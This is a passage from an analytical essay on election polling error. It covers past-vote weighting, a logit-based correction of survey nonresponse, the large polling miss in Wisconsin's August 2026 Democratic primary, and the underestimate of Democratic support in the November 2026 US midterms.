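Those odds apply to unweighted random samples, and few pollsters were publishing anything like that. In a tied race, the lead in an unweighted poll of 863 people has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Much of that variation comes from chance differences in how many past Biden and Trump voters the pollster reaches, which past-vote weighting removes. If 94% of past voters stay loyal, as in the invented polls, the standard deviation falls to about 1.6 points, or 1.9 if a tenth of the electorate is new and evenly split. Then 81% to 88% of polls should fall within 2.5 points, instead of 54%. In Silver's count, 78% did. Firms using different methods could easily have produced that figure without herding, and similar weighting was also the likelier explanation according to the NBC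 analysis.

Pasek and colleagues tested directly for herding by comparing each poll with the average of other firms' polls in the seven days before its release and in the seven days after. If a firm copied other polls, its own should be closer to the earlier average, which it could see, than to the later one. Only one firm showed that pattern to a significant degree. The test is limited, though, because the averages hardly moved in the autumn of 2024, so a firm that copied the earlier average would have been close to the later one too.

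Their reweighting experiment is better evidence. When they applied the same weights to the firms' raw samples, the results varied about as much as the firms' own weighted figures, so herding isn't needed to explain the agreement. Weighting by past vote also narrowed the spread more in the experiment than the figures quoted earlier suggest, because those figures came from different sets of polls. Among polls that had asked how people voted in 2020, the standard deviation of the errors was 5.2 points with demographic weights, and adding past vote reduced it by about a point.

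Polls with similar headline figures disagreed about groups of voters. Some had Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters and others had her behind. Her lead among young adults, white graduates and independents varied by 15 to 20 points from firm to firm. Small samples explain some of this, but weighting to past vote also fixes the balance between the two sides in the whole sample without fixing who makes up each side. When headline figures match despite such different electorates, a forecaster should suspect that much of the agreement comes from the weighting target.

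### Correcting one election with the error from the last

Chooi's correction, based on the 2016 error, moved every state's estimate by the same amount. Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, tested a more flexible version in November 2026. They used the same survey, the Cooperative Election Study, and grouped respondents into 436 congressional districts, counting the District of Columbia as one. They kept only respondents who had voted according to official records, 26,951 in 2020 and 22,061 in 2024.

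They first estimated the Republican share of the two-party vote in each district with MRP, using demographics and the previous election result. These estimates were too low by an average of 16 to 18 points on the share in both years. The errors were largest in Republican districts, partly because MRP pulls unusual districts toward the general pattern. The correction therefore has two parts, a shift and a stretch:

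logit(corrected share) = (logit(estimated share) − b) ÷ (1 − λ).

The logit of a share is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share to the remainder. It turns 50% into zero and spreads out shares near 0% and 100%. Metrick and Wang chose b = −0.752 and λ = 0.275 so that the 2020 errors no longer depended on how Republican a district was. With these values, an estimate of 35% becomes 54.6%, and one of 20% becomes 29.4%.

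The same two numbers, applied unchanged to 2024, gave a typical error of 4.1 points on the share, and the 95% ranges contained the result in 98.2% of districts. A simpler correction that worked directly on percentages had a typical error of 5.8 points, and its ranges contained the result in 91.5% of districts.

The correction used only two numbers from the election four years earlier, yet it removed roughly nine tenths of the average error. The estimates still understated the Republican share by 1.6 points and the Republican lead by 3.2 points, which is more than twice Trump's national margin. Of the eight districts that fell outside their ranges, seven were more Republican than expected, and three of those seven were among the tenth of districts that had swung furthest toward Trump. Metrick and Wang suggest that a panel is least likely to have recruited the newest members of a party's coalition,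 a description that fits the new voters in Clinton's poll.

More detailed corrections did worse. The sample's general tilt carried over from one election to the next, but most of the finer patterns in its errors did not. One version let the shift vary with a district's Black population, because an early analysis of the 2024 errors had suggested a connection. The researchers checked for the same connection in 2020, as they had planned beforehand, and did not find it. Errors related to the Hispanic population, which were large in 2020, shrank by more than three quarters in 2024.

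The study also measured how much error remains after ordinary weighting. In an evenly divided district, 37.5% of the 2020 survey's respondents would have been Republican voters before weighting, and 45.4% after. Weighting removed more than half of the error, but the survey would still have shown the Democrat about nine points ahead in a tied race.

This was not quite a forecast, because the researchers used respondents' reports of how they had voted, official records of who had turned out, and census data published after the election. They also had only one pair of elections, and Trump was the Republican candidate in both. They cite an earlier study of telephone polls before the 1988 presidential election, which found nonresponse in the opposite direction. In an evenly divided state, 53.4% of respondents would have backed the Republican, George H. W. Bush. A pollster who applied that correction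 in 2024 would have estimated an even lower share for Trump.

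## Wisconsin's August 2026 primary and weights that changed nothing

Metrick and Wang could correct a survey because the same two parties had fought an earlier election. Pollsters have nothing comparable for a primary, in which voters choose a party's candidate. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor on 11 August 2026, David Crowley, the centre-left head of Milwaukee County's government, beat Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist in the state legislature, by 39.8% to 39.3%. FiftyPlusOne's final polling average had put Hong 20 points ahead, according to G. Elliott Morris, who writes Strength In Numbers.

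Crowley dropped out of the race in early July and came back on 18 July, and two other leading candidates quit that month. In *Wisconsin surprise raises big questions about polls and Dem voters*, Clement (2026) counted seven polls in the last three weeks of the race. Only two were taken after Mandela Barnes, the last candidate to leave, withdrew on 30 July.

Large polling errors are normal in primaries. Morris reports in *Can we trust the polls in 2026* that polls of Senate and governor primaries over the past decade missed the lead by 13 points on average, and by 20 or more about a tenth of the time.

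### Why primaries are hard to weight

Past-vote weighting helps little in a Democratic primary because most primary voters backed the same party at the last general election. Weighting by ideology would help more, but nobody has an official count of how many primary voters are very liberal.

Primary voters are also hard to identify in Wisconsin, because the state has no party registration and anyone can vote in either party's primary. In *Mandela Barnes Withdraws from Wisconsin Governor's Race*, State Navigate, a nonprofit polling group, explains that it planned to contact people who had voted in past Democratic primaries, then learned that the state doesn't record which party's primary a person voted in.

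One solution is to weight a sample to all registered voters and let respondents say which primary they will vote in. Marquette Law School (2026) did this in late July, using demographics, partisanship and the 2020 presidential result, and got 407 Democratic primary voters. But those targets describe registered voters as a whole, so they can't correct the sample if young, enthusiastic Democrats are too numerous among the people who choose the Democratic primary. The age mix mattered a great deal because Hong had 66% of voters under 30 and 14% of those aged 60 or over in Marquette's published breakdown.

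State Navigate instead set targets for the primary electorate, starting from past primary voters and adjusting for other recent primaries. About 1.3% of the text messages it sent for its July poll got valid answers. Young people, who are usually hard to reach, replied at least as readily as everyone else. State Navigate thought this might indicate high youth turnout and said it was willing to adjust its expected weights slightly to fit the responses. Such an adjustment carries the same risk as Opinium's attitude targets in 2016, which were partly based on its own samples.

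A week before the Wisconsin vote, polls of Michigan's Senate primary overstated the lead of another progressive, Abdul El-Sayed, by 12 points. In response, State Navigate halved its weighting target for people under 30, from 18% to 9%, and raised its target for people aged 65 or over from 34% to 44%. State Navigate's *Wisconsin 2026 Democratic Primaries* (2026) reports that Hong still led by at least 20 points in the resulting poll of 1,473 people, taken from 3 to 6 August.

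### Reweighting State Navigate's interviews

State Navigate gave Morris its individual poll responses and let him publish what he found. He had built the group's weighting program and sat on its polling committee. In *I reanalyzed the raw data from Wisconsin's primary polls*, he first rules out a processing mistake by using the group's own weighting targets to reproduce its published figures almost exactly.

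He then took new targets from L2, a commercial voter file. He defined the likely electorate in two ways, first as Democrats and nonpartisans who had voted in at least 11% of the even-year primaries open to them, and then as people listed as having voted in a Democratic primary since 2016. Among voters whose age was in the file, 52% to 53% were 65 or over and 2% to 3% were under 30 under both definitions. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both definitions use the same file, and its record of who voted in Democratic primaries must be partly guesswork.

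Morris weighted the August interviews to these targets by party, age, race, sex and education. In another version, he also weighted by income and ideology, which lowered the share of "very liberal" voters from about 38% to the 25% found by a 2016 exit poll.

| Weights applied to the August interviews | Hong's lead | Hong's lead if 70% of voters of unknown age were under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw result) | +23.8 | – |
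| State Navigate's published weights | about +23 | – |
| Voter-file targets | +13.8 | +19.7 |
| Voter-file targets, ideology and income | +2.4 | +8.4 |
| Result | −0.5 | |

All the leads appear to exclude undecided voters. Morris's reproduction of the published poll had Hong at 44.0% and Crowley at 23.3%, with about 10% undecided. Removing the undecided voters increases Hong's lead from 20.7 points to 23.

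The published weights therefore changed the lead by about one point. Morris attributes the small change to a sample that already resembled its targets. As with the British polls of 2015, whose raw and published results also agreed, the small gap between weighted and unweighted results was not evidence of accuracy.

The voter-file targets cut the error on the lead from about 24 points to about 14. In his September article, *All polls are models now*, Morris wrote that the error had fallen to about 10 points, but the August analysis shows that it fell by about 10 points.

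### The voters without a birth date

Even the 10-point fall depends on faulty age data. Wisconsin does not sell voters' birth dates, so L2 has to find them elsewhere, which is easier for people who have been registered for decades. John Johnson of Marquette Law School compared the file with official counts and found that L2 had ages for only 3% of registered voters under 25, but 94% of those aged 65 or over. Only 5% of registered voters with a known age were under 35, when the true figure was 22.5%. The missing ages mostly explain why the electorate appeared to be 2% to 3% under 30.

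Morris had already tested this in a footnote, which is the source of the table's last column. Replying to Johnson in *What percent of Wisconsin likely Democratic primary voters are ages 18-30?* (2026), he estimated the true share from neighbouring Minnesota, where the file has better age data. He started with Johnson's figure of 14% for Wisconsin's 2024 general election. He subtracted three points because the share of people aged 18 to 30 in Minnesota was that much lower among likely Democratic primary voters than among 2024 voters. He then subtracted two more because Wisconsin's voters were slightly older than Minnesota's, which gave him 9%.

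But State Navigate also used 9% as its target in August. Having too many people under 30 may have made its July poll less accurate, but by Morris's estimate that cannot explain the August error. Any improvement must have come from the other targets, such as party or the share of older voters.

State Navigate's own stress test supports this. Before the vote, State Navigate reweighted the August poll to an electorate with 7% under 30, 51% aged 65 or over and more Black voters. Hong still led 41% to 24%, so using an age mix close to the voter file's reduced the lead by only a few points.

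If 8% or 9% of voters were under 30, Morris's figures imply that the voter-file targets leave Hong about 16 or 17 points ahead. Better targets would then have removed about seven of the 24 points of error. Morris still attributed 10 points to the weights after making the correction, which seems too high unless ideology is included.

### What pollsters could have known before the vote

Morris chose his targets after the result, but similar ones were available earlier. On 5 August Crowley's campaign published a memo, *Crowley Surging as Democratic Primary Reaches Final Days* (Randolph, 2026), that reweighted the campaign's own poll by age. The poll had Hong ahead by 42% to 24%, and 30% of its respondents were 45 or younger. Reweighting that group to 16%, its estimated share of the 2022 primary electorate, halved her lead to nine points, 36% to 27%.

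The campaign had an interest in making the race look close, and its age data probably had gaps like L2's. Hong still led its poll by nine points, and Crowley tied her only after respondents had heard more about both candidates. Barry Burden, a political scientist quoted in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Will Francesca Hong be the latest democratic socialist*, said before the vote that Crowley could win only if the polls were off by more than 20 points.

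State Navigate had also checked the ages in the voter file and found good reason to distrust them. The file listed many voters as born in 1800, and about half of the respondents with that birth year were under 30. The group said it was hard to imagine an electorate with less than 8% of voters under 30.

Past primaries were a doubtful guide to who would vote in this one. In *A Look at 2026 Primary Polling in Wisconsin*, Marquette put turnout at 792,009, 24% higher than in the 2024 Democratic Senate primary and 47% higher than in the 2018 primary for governor. Nobody knows how the additional voters differed from the regular ones.

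The ideology target was also available, but nobody had a strong reason to choose it because it came from a presidential primary ten years earlier, and Democrats' views may have changed since then. A pollster could still have discovered that ideology mattered by changing the target, which moved Hong's lead by about 11 points. That shift would have been a useful warning even without knowing the right figure.

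### The error that better targets left

State Navigate's breakdown by voting history suggests that there was a limit to how much turnout targets could have reduced Hong's lead. She led by 50 points among people who had voted in none of the last four primaries, by 32 among those who had voted in one or two, by 15 among those who had voted in three, and by eight among those who had voted in all four. She would have led by at least eight points however a pollster weighted those groups. Sampling error on the lead was about four points, so most of the remaining error must have come from people who changed their minds or from unrepresentative respondents within each group.

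Some people clearly changed their minds. Morris matched 633 people who had answered both State Navigate polls, and Hong's lead among them fell from 33.6 points to 27.1 in about 10 days. At that pace, it would have fallen another three or four points by the election. He estimates the late movement at five to 10 points, and the higher estimates require the movement to have sped up.

The race may well have shifted toward Crowley late in the campaign. Among the 40 people who were undecided in July but had since chosen a candidate, he won twice as many as Hong. The state's popular governor was campaigning with him, and Axios' *Pollsters missed again in Wisconsin. Here's why* (2026) reports that Hong ran no television advertisements in the final stretch to answer attacks on her. Chaz Nuttycombe, State Navigate's founder, also suspected that some regular Republican voters had voted in the primary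 to stop her.

Marquette attributes most of the change to late deciders. Hong had 38% in its last poll, close to her actual 39.3%, and the law school argued that her supporters were therefore not overrepresented. The argument is weak because 34% of respondents were undecided. Hong had about 58% of those who had chosen a candidate, so if the poll represented her supporters accurately, she gained almost nothing, on balance, from everyone else. That is possible, since older voters were the most undecided and the least keen on her. But the poll could also have included too many Hong supporters and missed some who joined her later.

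Nuttycombe blamed nonresponse bias, telling Clement that one candidate's voters "wanted to answer polls". The re-interviews do not support this, since the same share of Hong's and Crowley's July supporters, 51.2%, answered again in August. But the comparison includes only people who answered the July poll, so it cannot show whose supporters ignored that poll.

Morris also tried a method that Rebecca Andridge, Brady West and colleagues published in 2019. He combined respondents' characteristics into a score predicting support for Hong, then compared the sample's average score with the expected electorate's. Weighting can correct the difference if only the characteristics in the score affect who responds. If vote choice also affects who responds, the true error is larger, and the method can be used to calculate how much larger under different assumptions.

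With the voter-file and ideology targets, Morris could explain Hong's share without assuming additional nonresponse bias, but not Crowley's. With State Navigate's targets, even the most extreme assumption left Hong near 49% of decided voters. The sample matched those targets, so the method had almost no difference to extrapolate from. Like weighting, the method can therefore miss a bad sample when a target is wrong. It also cannot distinguish nonresponse from late changes of mind.

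Morris's revised estimate for nonresponse was two to five points, but that depends on how he classifies ideology. If very liberal people were more likely than other Democrats to answer, the 11 points removed by the ideology target were also nonresponse bias, which a good target could correct. His estimates for late movement and ideology are also hard to reconcile. If opinion moved five to 10 points toward Crowley after the interviews, an accurate poll in early August would have had Hong about five to 10 points ahead. The version that had her only 2.4 points ahead came closest to the result but probably overcorrected.

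Morris used this case to argue that all polls are now models, and that most of State Navigate's error came from how it counted people, not from whom it reached. Low response rates support the broader argument. He cites a 2025 analysis of 2024 presidential polls in which random samples missed the lead by 3.3 points and non-random samples by 4.1, but non-random polls from firms that disclosed their methods missed by only 2.3. How a firm recruits people is therefore not enough to judge its polls. Wisconsin is a weaker example than he suggests, because the demographic and party targets explain less than half of the error, and the ideology target that explains much of the rest is a guess.

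### Minnesota and the idea of a single bias

After the Michigan and Wisconsin primaries, some observers wondered whether polls now overstate support for progressives. Courtney Kennedy of Ipsos told Desjardins and Anderson in *Why primary polls appear to be so inaccurate this year* that cheap text-message polls in Michigan had reached too many engaged, younger progressives, while a telephone poll had done better. She considered Wisconsin different because so many voters there were undecided.

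Minnesota held its Democratic Senate primary on the same night as Wisconsin's. SurveyUSA's last poll for the television station KSTP had Angie Craig, a moderate, two points ahead of the progressive Peggy Flanagan. Flanagan won by 19.6 points, so the poll missed the margin by about 22 points, in the opposite ideological direction from the polling error in Wisconsin.

Too many young respondents would have shifted SurveyUSA's poll toward Flanagan, but the poll underestimated her. In an April poll by Public Policy Polling for the Democratic Lt. Governors Association (2026), she led by 50 points among voters under 45. Either SurveyUSA's sample was not too young, or some larger error outweighed the effect.

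The evidence from Minnesota is still limited, because the 22-point miss came from one poll. *Flanagan's Lead Over Craig Doubles to 14 Points*, also from the association, reports a late-July poll by Public Policy Polling that missed by only about six points. The association was supporting Flanagan, the progressive, so it may have been more willing to publish a result that favoured her. But even this poll understated her lead, and the firm had conducted two thirds of its April interviews by text message.

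Other primaries are also evidence against a constant bias. In 2016, according to State Navigate, polls of the Democratic presidential primaries underestimated the left-wing candidate Bernie Sanders by 12 points in Wisconsin and 21 in Michigan, the two states where polls overestimated progressives in 2026. Chris Pappas won New Hampshire's Senate primary in September 2026 by 32 points, after one poll had put his lead at 13 points and another at 56. Subtracting Wisconsin's error from every progressive's lead would have made the Minnesota forecast much worse.

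## The US midterms of November 2026

In the 2026 primaries, polls overestimated support for progressives in some states and underestimated it in others. In the general election on 3 November, almost all the large polling errors were underestimates of Democratic support. The party won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 258 House seats, the largest House majority since 1992 according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

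Before the vote, people mostly worried about the opposite error, that polls would underestimate Republicans. *The Washington Post*, quoted in Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026), calculated that polls had leaned toward one party by an average of two points over 14 election cycles. In 2016, 2020 and 2024, they had leaned toward the Democrats. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warned of fake respondents and of unknowns about the election itself.

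### How far the polls were off

The generic ballot is a question about which party people want in the House. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) put the Democrats' average lead on it at about nine points in the last three weeks. Nate Silver's average also had them nine points ahead, according to Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026).

The Democrats' lead in the House vote grew as the count went on. It was about 12 points two days after the election and 13.5 points on 10 November, when Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026) reported that it was the largest for either party since 1974. By 2 December it had reached 14.2 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026). The polls therefore underestimated the lead by about five points, or the Democrats' share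 by about two and a half. A forecaster who had corrected the polls for the 2024 error would have lowered the predicted lead by roughly three more points and underestimated it by about eight.

The errors in individual races were smaller on average. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), Pew's first assessment, compared polling averages with the results of 27 Senate and governor races and the House vote. Keeter concluded that the polls had captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), a FingerLakes1.com report, gives figures from the first version of his analysis. Democrats' margins beat their polling averages by at least two points in 23 of the 27 races, and by about four points on average. One exception was Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro,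 whose lead the polls overstated by a little under three points.

Morris found average polling errors of 3.3 points in Senate and House races and 3.2 in races for governor. With the generic ballot included, the average was 3.5 points, compared with a typical error of 2.8 since 1998. That made 2026 the fourth-worst year in his data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016. *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) rejected claims that 2026 was the worst general election ever for polls.

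Some of the most closely watched races had much larger errors, especially in the South. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compared RealClearPolling's final averages with the vote count the day after the election.

| Race | Lead in final average | Lead in early count | Error on the lead | Undecided or other in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat +2.6 | Democrat +12.1 | 9.5 | 4.4% |
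| Texas, governor | Republican +2.3 | Democrat +7.1 | 9.4 | 2.9% |
| Georgia, Senate | Democrat +8.6 | Democrat +18.0 | 9.4 | 4.8% |
| North Carolina, Senate | Democrat +11.0 | Democrat +19.6 | 8.6 | 5.4% |
| Georgia, governor | Democrat +0.3 | Democrat +8.6 | 8.3 | 2.3% |
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican +2.6 | Democrat +4.4 | 7.0 | 6.6% |
| Iowa, Senate | Tie | Democrat +4.1 | 4.1 | 5.8% |
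| Ohio, governor | Democrat +4.5 | Democrat +7.9 | 3.4 | 5.3% |

Undecided voters could explain the errors in Iowa and Ohio if nearly all of them chose the Democrat, which is unlikely. In Texas and Georgia, even that would not have been enough. If everyone who was undecided in the Texas Senate race had voted for the Democrat, James Talarico, he would have won by 7.0 points, five fewer than his actual margin. His opponent, Ken Paxton, finished 3.5 points below his share in the polls. Either some people who had told pollsters they supported Paxton changed their minds or stayed at home, or the samples contained too many of his supporters.

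### Trump voters who stop saying so

Most pollsters had adopted past-vote weighting by 2024 to correct a shortage of Trump supporters in their samples. In a presentation on the method, Nishimura (2025) called past vote the ideal variable for correcting nonresponse in election polls because it is related both to how people will vote and to whether they answer polls. But Nishimura also listed errors in recalled vote, such as people's tendency to claim they backed the winner.

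That tendency would have made weighted polls too favourable to the Democrats in 2026, since Trump had won in 2024. But an unpopular winner can have the opposite effect, as Morris (2026) explained in *These 2024 Trump voters no longer admit to voting for him*. If some of Trump's disappointed voters stop saying they voted for him, weighting to his share of the 2024 vote gives extra influence to the more loyal people who still say so, as it could with the SNP's 2011 voters in Scotland.

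In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people that perfectly represents the electorate, the Democrats lead by 550 to 450, or 10 points.

| Actual 2024 vote | People | Now want Democrats | Now want Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 450 | 45 | 405 |
| Harris | 450 | 435 | 15 |
| Neither | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Suppose that 20 of the Trump voters say they did not vote in 2024, and that 15 of those 20 now support the Democrats. The pollster sees 430 Trump voters and 120 non-voters, and weights the two groups back to 450 and 100. The weighting removes the equivalent of 20 people from the reported non-voters, who are 71% Democratic, and adds 20 to the reported Trump voters, who are 7% Democratic. The Democratic lead falls from 10 points to 7.4.

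The error doesn't depend mainly on how loyal the remaining respondents are. Even if all 20 still wanted the Republicans, the weights would cut the lead to 8.1 points, because the pollster would be replacing supposed non-voters, who lean Democratic, with Trump voters. If the original 20 claimed to have voted for Harris, the lead would fall further, to 6.4 points.

### What the panels found

Researchers can measure false recall by questioning the same people more than once. Nuttycombe and Foley did this for State Navigate before the election in *Total Recall Bias*, using surveys that Verasight had conducted for Strength In Numbers and the magazine *The Argument*. They concluded that a disproportionate number of Trump voters no longer said they had supported him, and that the polls therefore contained too many Trump voters.

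The people who changed their answers were concentrated in the groups where Trump had gained most in 2024. They tended to be younger, non-white, less regular voters who were disaffected with politics and unhappy with his performance. Most switched to saying they had not voted or had voted for a third party, rather than for Harris.

This partly matches earlier research, which Nuttycombe and Foley summarise. The standard finding, from panels in the Netherlands, Canada, France and Norway, is that people's recalled votes drift from what they reported earlier toward the party they now prefer. Nuttycombe and Foley's main sources for this are Van Elsas and colleagues (2014) and Durand, Deslauriers and Valois (2015). Durand and her colleagues call the drift reconciliation. It was most common among people with little interest in politics and unstable preferences, and the wish to give a respectable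 answer mattered less.

In the Norwegian panels described by Waldahl and Aardal (2000), people who had switched parties misremembered their earlier vote several times as often as people who had not. Most of those errors favoured their new party. In the American panels, however, few people falsely claimed to have voted for Harris. This difference affects the forecast because, in the invented sample, a false claim to have voted for Harris distorts the result more than a false claim to have stayed at home.

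Nuttycombe and Foley estimated that false recall made a typical generic-ballot poll understate the Democratic lead by about two points. Using Verasight's data alone, they put the error at one point. In the invented sample, an error of one to two points would require only about 8 to 16 of the 450 Trump voters (roughly 2% to 3.5%) to say they had not voted. In September, Morris estimated the error at 0.8 points, using a simulation based on published research on misreporting.

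The role of Trump's unpopularity is less clear. Nuttycombe and Foley describe the people who changed their answers as unhappy with him, and Morris found that they largely disapproved of him. But Nuttycombe and Foley also report that the rate of changed answers hardly varied with approval. If so, many of these people must still have approved of him, because most of his voters did. The weights would understate support for the Democrats either way, but by less if the people denying their vote were still Republicans.

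Strength In Numbers (2026) had looked for the problem in August by predicting each respondent's support for Trump from demographics and location. If his marginal voters were dropping out of the self-described Trump group, average predicted support in that group should have risen. It fell by 0.4 points between May 2025 and August 2026, well within the margin of error. This is evidence against a large change in the group's make-up, but the test can't detect Trump voters who deny their vote and otherwise resemble those who admit it.

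### Virginia's warning in 2025

Nuttycombe and Foley also pointed to Virginia's election for governor in November 2025. Harris had won the state by just under six points in 2024, and the average 2025 sample among pollsters who published recalled vote matched that result. But in the exit poll, 2025 voters recalled backing Harris by 11.7 points. Weighting to the 2024 result had given those polls too many Trump voters.

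Nuttycombe and Foley allow half a point for misreporting, which leaves a true figure of about 11.2 points, so the polls' mix of past voters was more than five points too favourable to Trump. Since nearly everyone voted for the same party again, that mix alone would understate the Democrat's lead by about five points.

The main problem was that Harris's voters turned out at a higher rate than Trump's in 2025, so the 2024 result was the wrong weighting target for that electorate. False recall contributed very little, and perfect records of how each respondent voted in 2024 would not have helped a pollster who used that target.

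State Navigate weighted its Virginia polls by party identification instead, setting the target from other surveys and data on past electorates. Harris's margin in its respondents' recalled 2024 vote was within 0.3 points of her margin in the exit poll. The polls still understated the Democrat slightly, because they showed 96.4% of Trump voters supporting the Republican, Winsome Earle-Sears, when about 93% did. The party identification target was also an estimate, but the alternative was to guess how far the 2025 electorate would differ from the 2024 one, with no recent result as a guide.

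### The case for turnout

After the 2026 election, Morris argued that turnout explained most of the error. He thought high-quality polls had reached a politically representative sample of the public, but their likely-voter models had wrongly predicted which of those people would vote. He also thought the models that relied most on voting history had done worst.

His main evidence came from the Strength In Numbers/Verasight polls, which weight all adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Harris had won by 5.2 points among respondents who said they would "definitely" vote in 2026. The Voter Poll, a survey of 2026 voters published by CNN, found a similar margin for her of about five points among people who actually voted. In the September and October polls, the "definitely" group favoured the Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, one point more than the actual margin.

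Each group of past voters also behaved much as it did in The Voter Poll.

| 2024 vote | House vote in the final Strength In Numbers poll, "definitely" voting (Democratic–Republican) | House vote in The Voter Poll (Democratic–Republican) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9%–89% | 7%–91% |
| Harris | 97%–2% | 97%–2% |
| Did not vote | 70%–22% | 71%–25% |

In most recent elections, likely voters had been more Republican than registered voters, though 2024 was an exception. Strength In Numbers' *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* (2026) reported in July that the most committed voters now leaned further toward the Democrats than the public did. This gave pollsters some warning that a turnout model based on the older pattern would move the result in the wrong direction.

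Several kinds of nonresponse are still possible despite the match on recalled vote. For example, Morris acknowledged that a poll could have the right number of Trump voters but too few who had switched to the Democrats, if those who switched avoided surveys. His poll found slightly more switching than The Voter Poll did, which is reassuring on this point.

A shortage of new voters is harder to rule out, because a sample can have the right balance between past Trump and Harris voters and still include too few people who skipped 2024. In The Voter Poll, those who skipped 2024 favoured the Democrats by 46 points, compared with about 10 points for everyone else. A poll with five too few of these new voters in every hundred respondents would therefore understate the Democratic lead by nearly two points.

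Errors may also have cancelled out. Keeter notes that Democratic supporters were more eager both to vote and to take surveys, and weighting by past vote may not remove the whole effect. A poll could include too many enthusiastic Democrats among its past Harris voters and still miss some other Democratic group. The match may also be partly due to chance. Each monthly poll has a margin of error of about 2.5 points on a share, so two polls combined have a margin of at least 3.5 points on the lead, and more when only part of the sample is used.

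The most serious limitation is that The Voter Poll also depends on recalled vote. If some Trump voters denied their 2024 vote in both surveys, the two could agree closely and both be wrong, so Morris's comparison cannot detect the problem that Nuttycombe and Foley described.

### Whether the explanations compete

False recall affects the weights a pollster gives to all adults, and the turnout model determines which of those adults count as voters, so both can lower the Democratic lead in the same poll. Both could also have contributed to the five-point error on the generic ballot, because an effect of one or two points would leave most of it unexplained.

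The Voter Poll's figures allow a rough estimate of how much turnout contributed. If one voter in ten skipped the 2024 election, the poll's three groups together give the Democrats a lead of 14.0 points, almost exactly the actual result. The calculation below keeps each group's behaviour the same and changes only the balance between past Trump and Harris voters.

| Assumed 2024 vote of the 2026 electorate | Democratic lead in the House vote |
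|---|---|
| Trump +1.5, as in the 2024 result | 8.2 |
| Harris +0.7, about the average in published polls | 10.2 |
| Harris +5.0, as in The Voter Poll | 14.0 |

A pollster who weighted likely voters to the 2024 result would have had the Democrats about eight points ahead, even if every group in the sample was perfectly representative. Most pollsters seem to have done a little better. Nuttycombe and Foley found that samples in polls published since September, excluding State Navigate's own, were on average 2.2 points more favourable to Harris than the 2024 result. Applying that gap nationally gives the second row of the table.

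By this estimate, the wrong balance of past voters accounts for almost four of the five points. Everything else accounts for about one point, which roughly matches the lower estimates of false recall. The match could be a coincidence, because only about half of the polls published recalled vote and many of those were state polls. The calculation also doesn't separate polls that had the wrong balance because of their turnout models from polls that had it because the pollster weighted likely voters directly to the 2024 result, as in Virginia.

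Nuttycombe and Foley had made both arguments before the vote. They estimated false recall and warned that pollsters were probably aiming for an electorate too Republican for a midterm. Morris, who sat on State Navigate's polling committee, had raised the recall problem in September. He disagrees with them mainly about how much each cause contributed.

The exact division between switching and turnout is uncertain because false recall can look like turnout. Someone who voted for Trump in 2024, voted Democratic in 2026 and claims to have skipped 2024 appears in the data as a new Democratic voter. *The Case of the Missing Trump Voters* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that switching by Trump voters played a big part in the election. If 3% of the 2024 Trump voters who turned out in 2026 told The Voter Poll that they had not voted in 2024, the 2026 electorate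 had backed Harris by under four points rather than five. Researchers would need answers that people gave soon after the 2024 election and official records of who voted in 2026 to separate the two causes properly.

Pollsters still had reason to weight by past vote. Nuttycombe and Foley thought that only a large shortage of Republican respondents could cancel out the bias they had found, but Democrats' greater willingness to answer could have produced such a shortage in an unweighted sample. Morris and Nir also defended the method. The final Strength In Numbers poll used it and put the Democrats ahead by 12 points, much closer to the result than the average poll. The poll weighted its sample of all adults to match the 2024 result, but the balance among likely voters could shift with respondents' intentions, so its electorate could differ from the one in 2024.

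### Comparing the pollsters

*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five firms' final polls in six close Senate races with the results. The firms did not all poll the same states, so the table also gives averages for Iowa, Kansas and Ohio, where errors are available for four of the firms. The last column shows whether a firm's errors leaned toward one party.

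| Pollster | Races | Average error on the lead | Average error in Iowa, Kansas and Ohio | Average lean of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | 6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | About 2 toward Republicans |
| AtlasIntel | 6 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 toward Democrats |
| YouGov | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 toward Republicans |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 toward Republicans |
| Emerson | 4 | 7.2 | – | – |

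The difference between the first two firms is too small to be meaningful. The Times and Siena's stated margins of error imply that chance alone would produce an average error of about 3.6 points on the lead. Their actual average error was 2.1 points, so they probably had some luck. Timing hurt InsiderAdvantage's average, since its Kansas poll was almost three weeks old by election day.

YouGov is the most useful test of the recall explanation. It records panellists' votes early, so later changes in how they report those votes should affect its weights much less. It still understated the Democrat in all five races, by an average of four points. Most of that error must have had another cause, such as turnout, nonresponse or late decisions.

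The Times and Siena fit both explanations. They published their 2024 polls without weighting by recalled vote, and their 2016 turnout model combined stated intention with voting history. If they worked the same way in 2026, false recall could not have affected their weights, and new voters who said they would turn out would have received at least some weight. But one accurate firm is not enough evidence to tell which of those choices helped.

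Morris's view that models based on voting history did worst fits Alabama's 2017 election, but not Britain's that year, when Ipsos MORI's strict rule based on stated intention also failed. Stated intention seems to work best when one side is unusually keen to vote. Pollsters can observe that enthusiasm before an election, but they can't be sure how many people who say they will vote will do so.

In Texas, the Times and Siena understated Talarico's lead by 5.0 points, AtlasIntel by 6.2 and YouGov by 8.1. Emerson's error was also large. AtlasIntel overstated the Democrats in four of the other five states, so adjusting its Texas poll for its errors in those states would have made it less accurate.

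## From differing results to a forecast range

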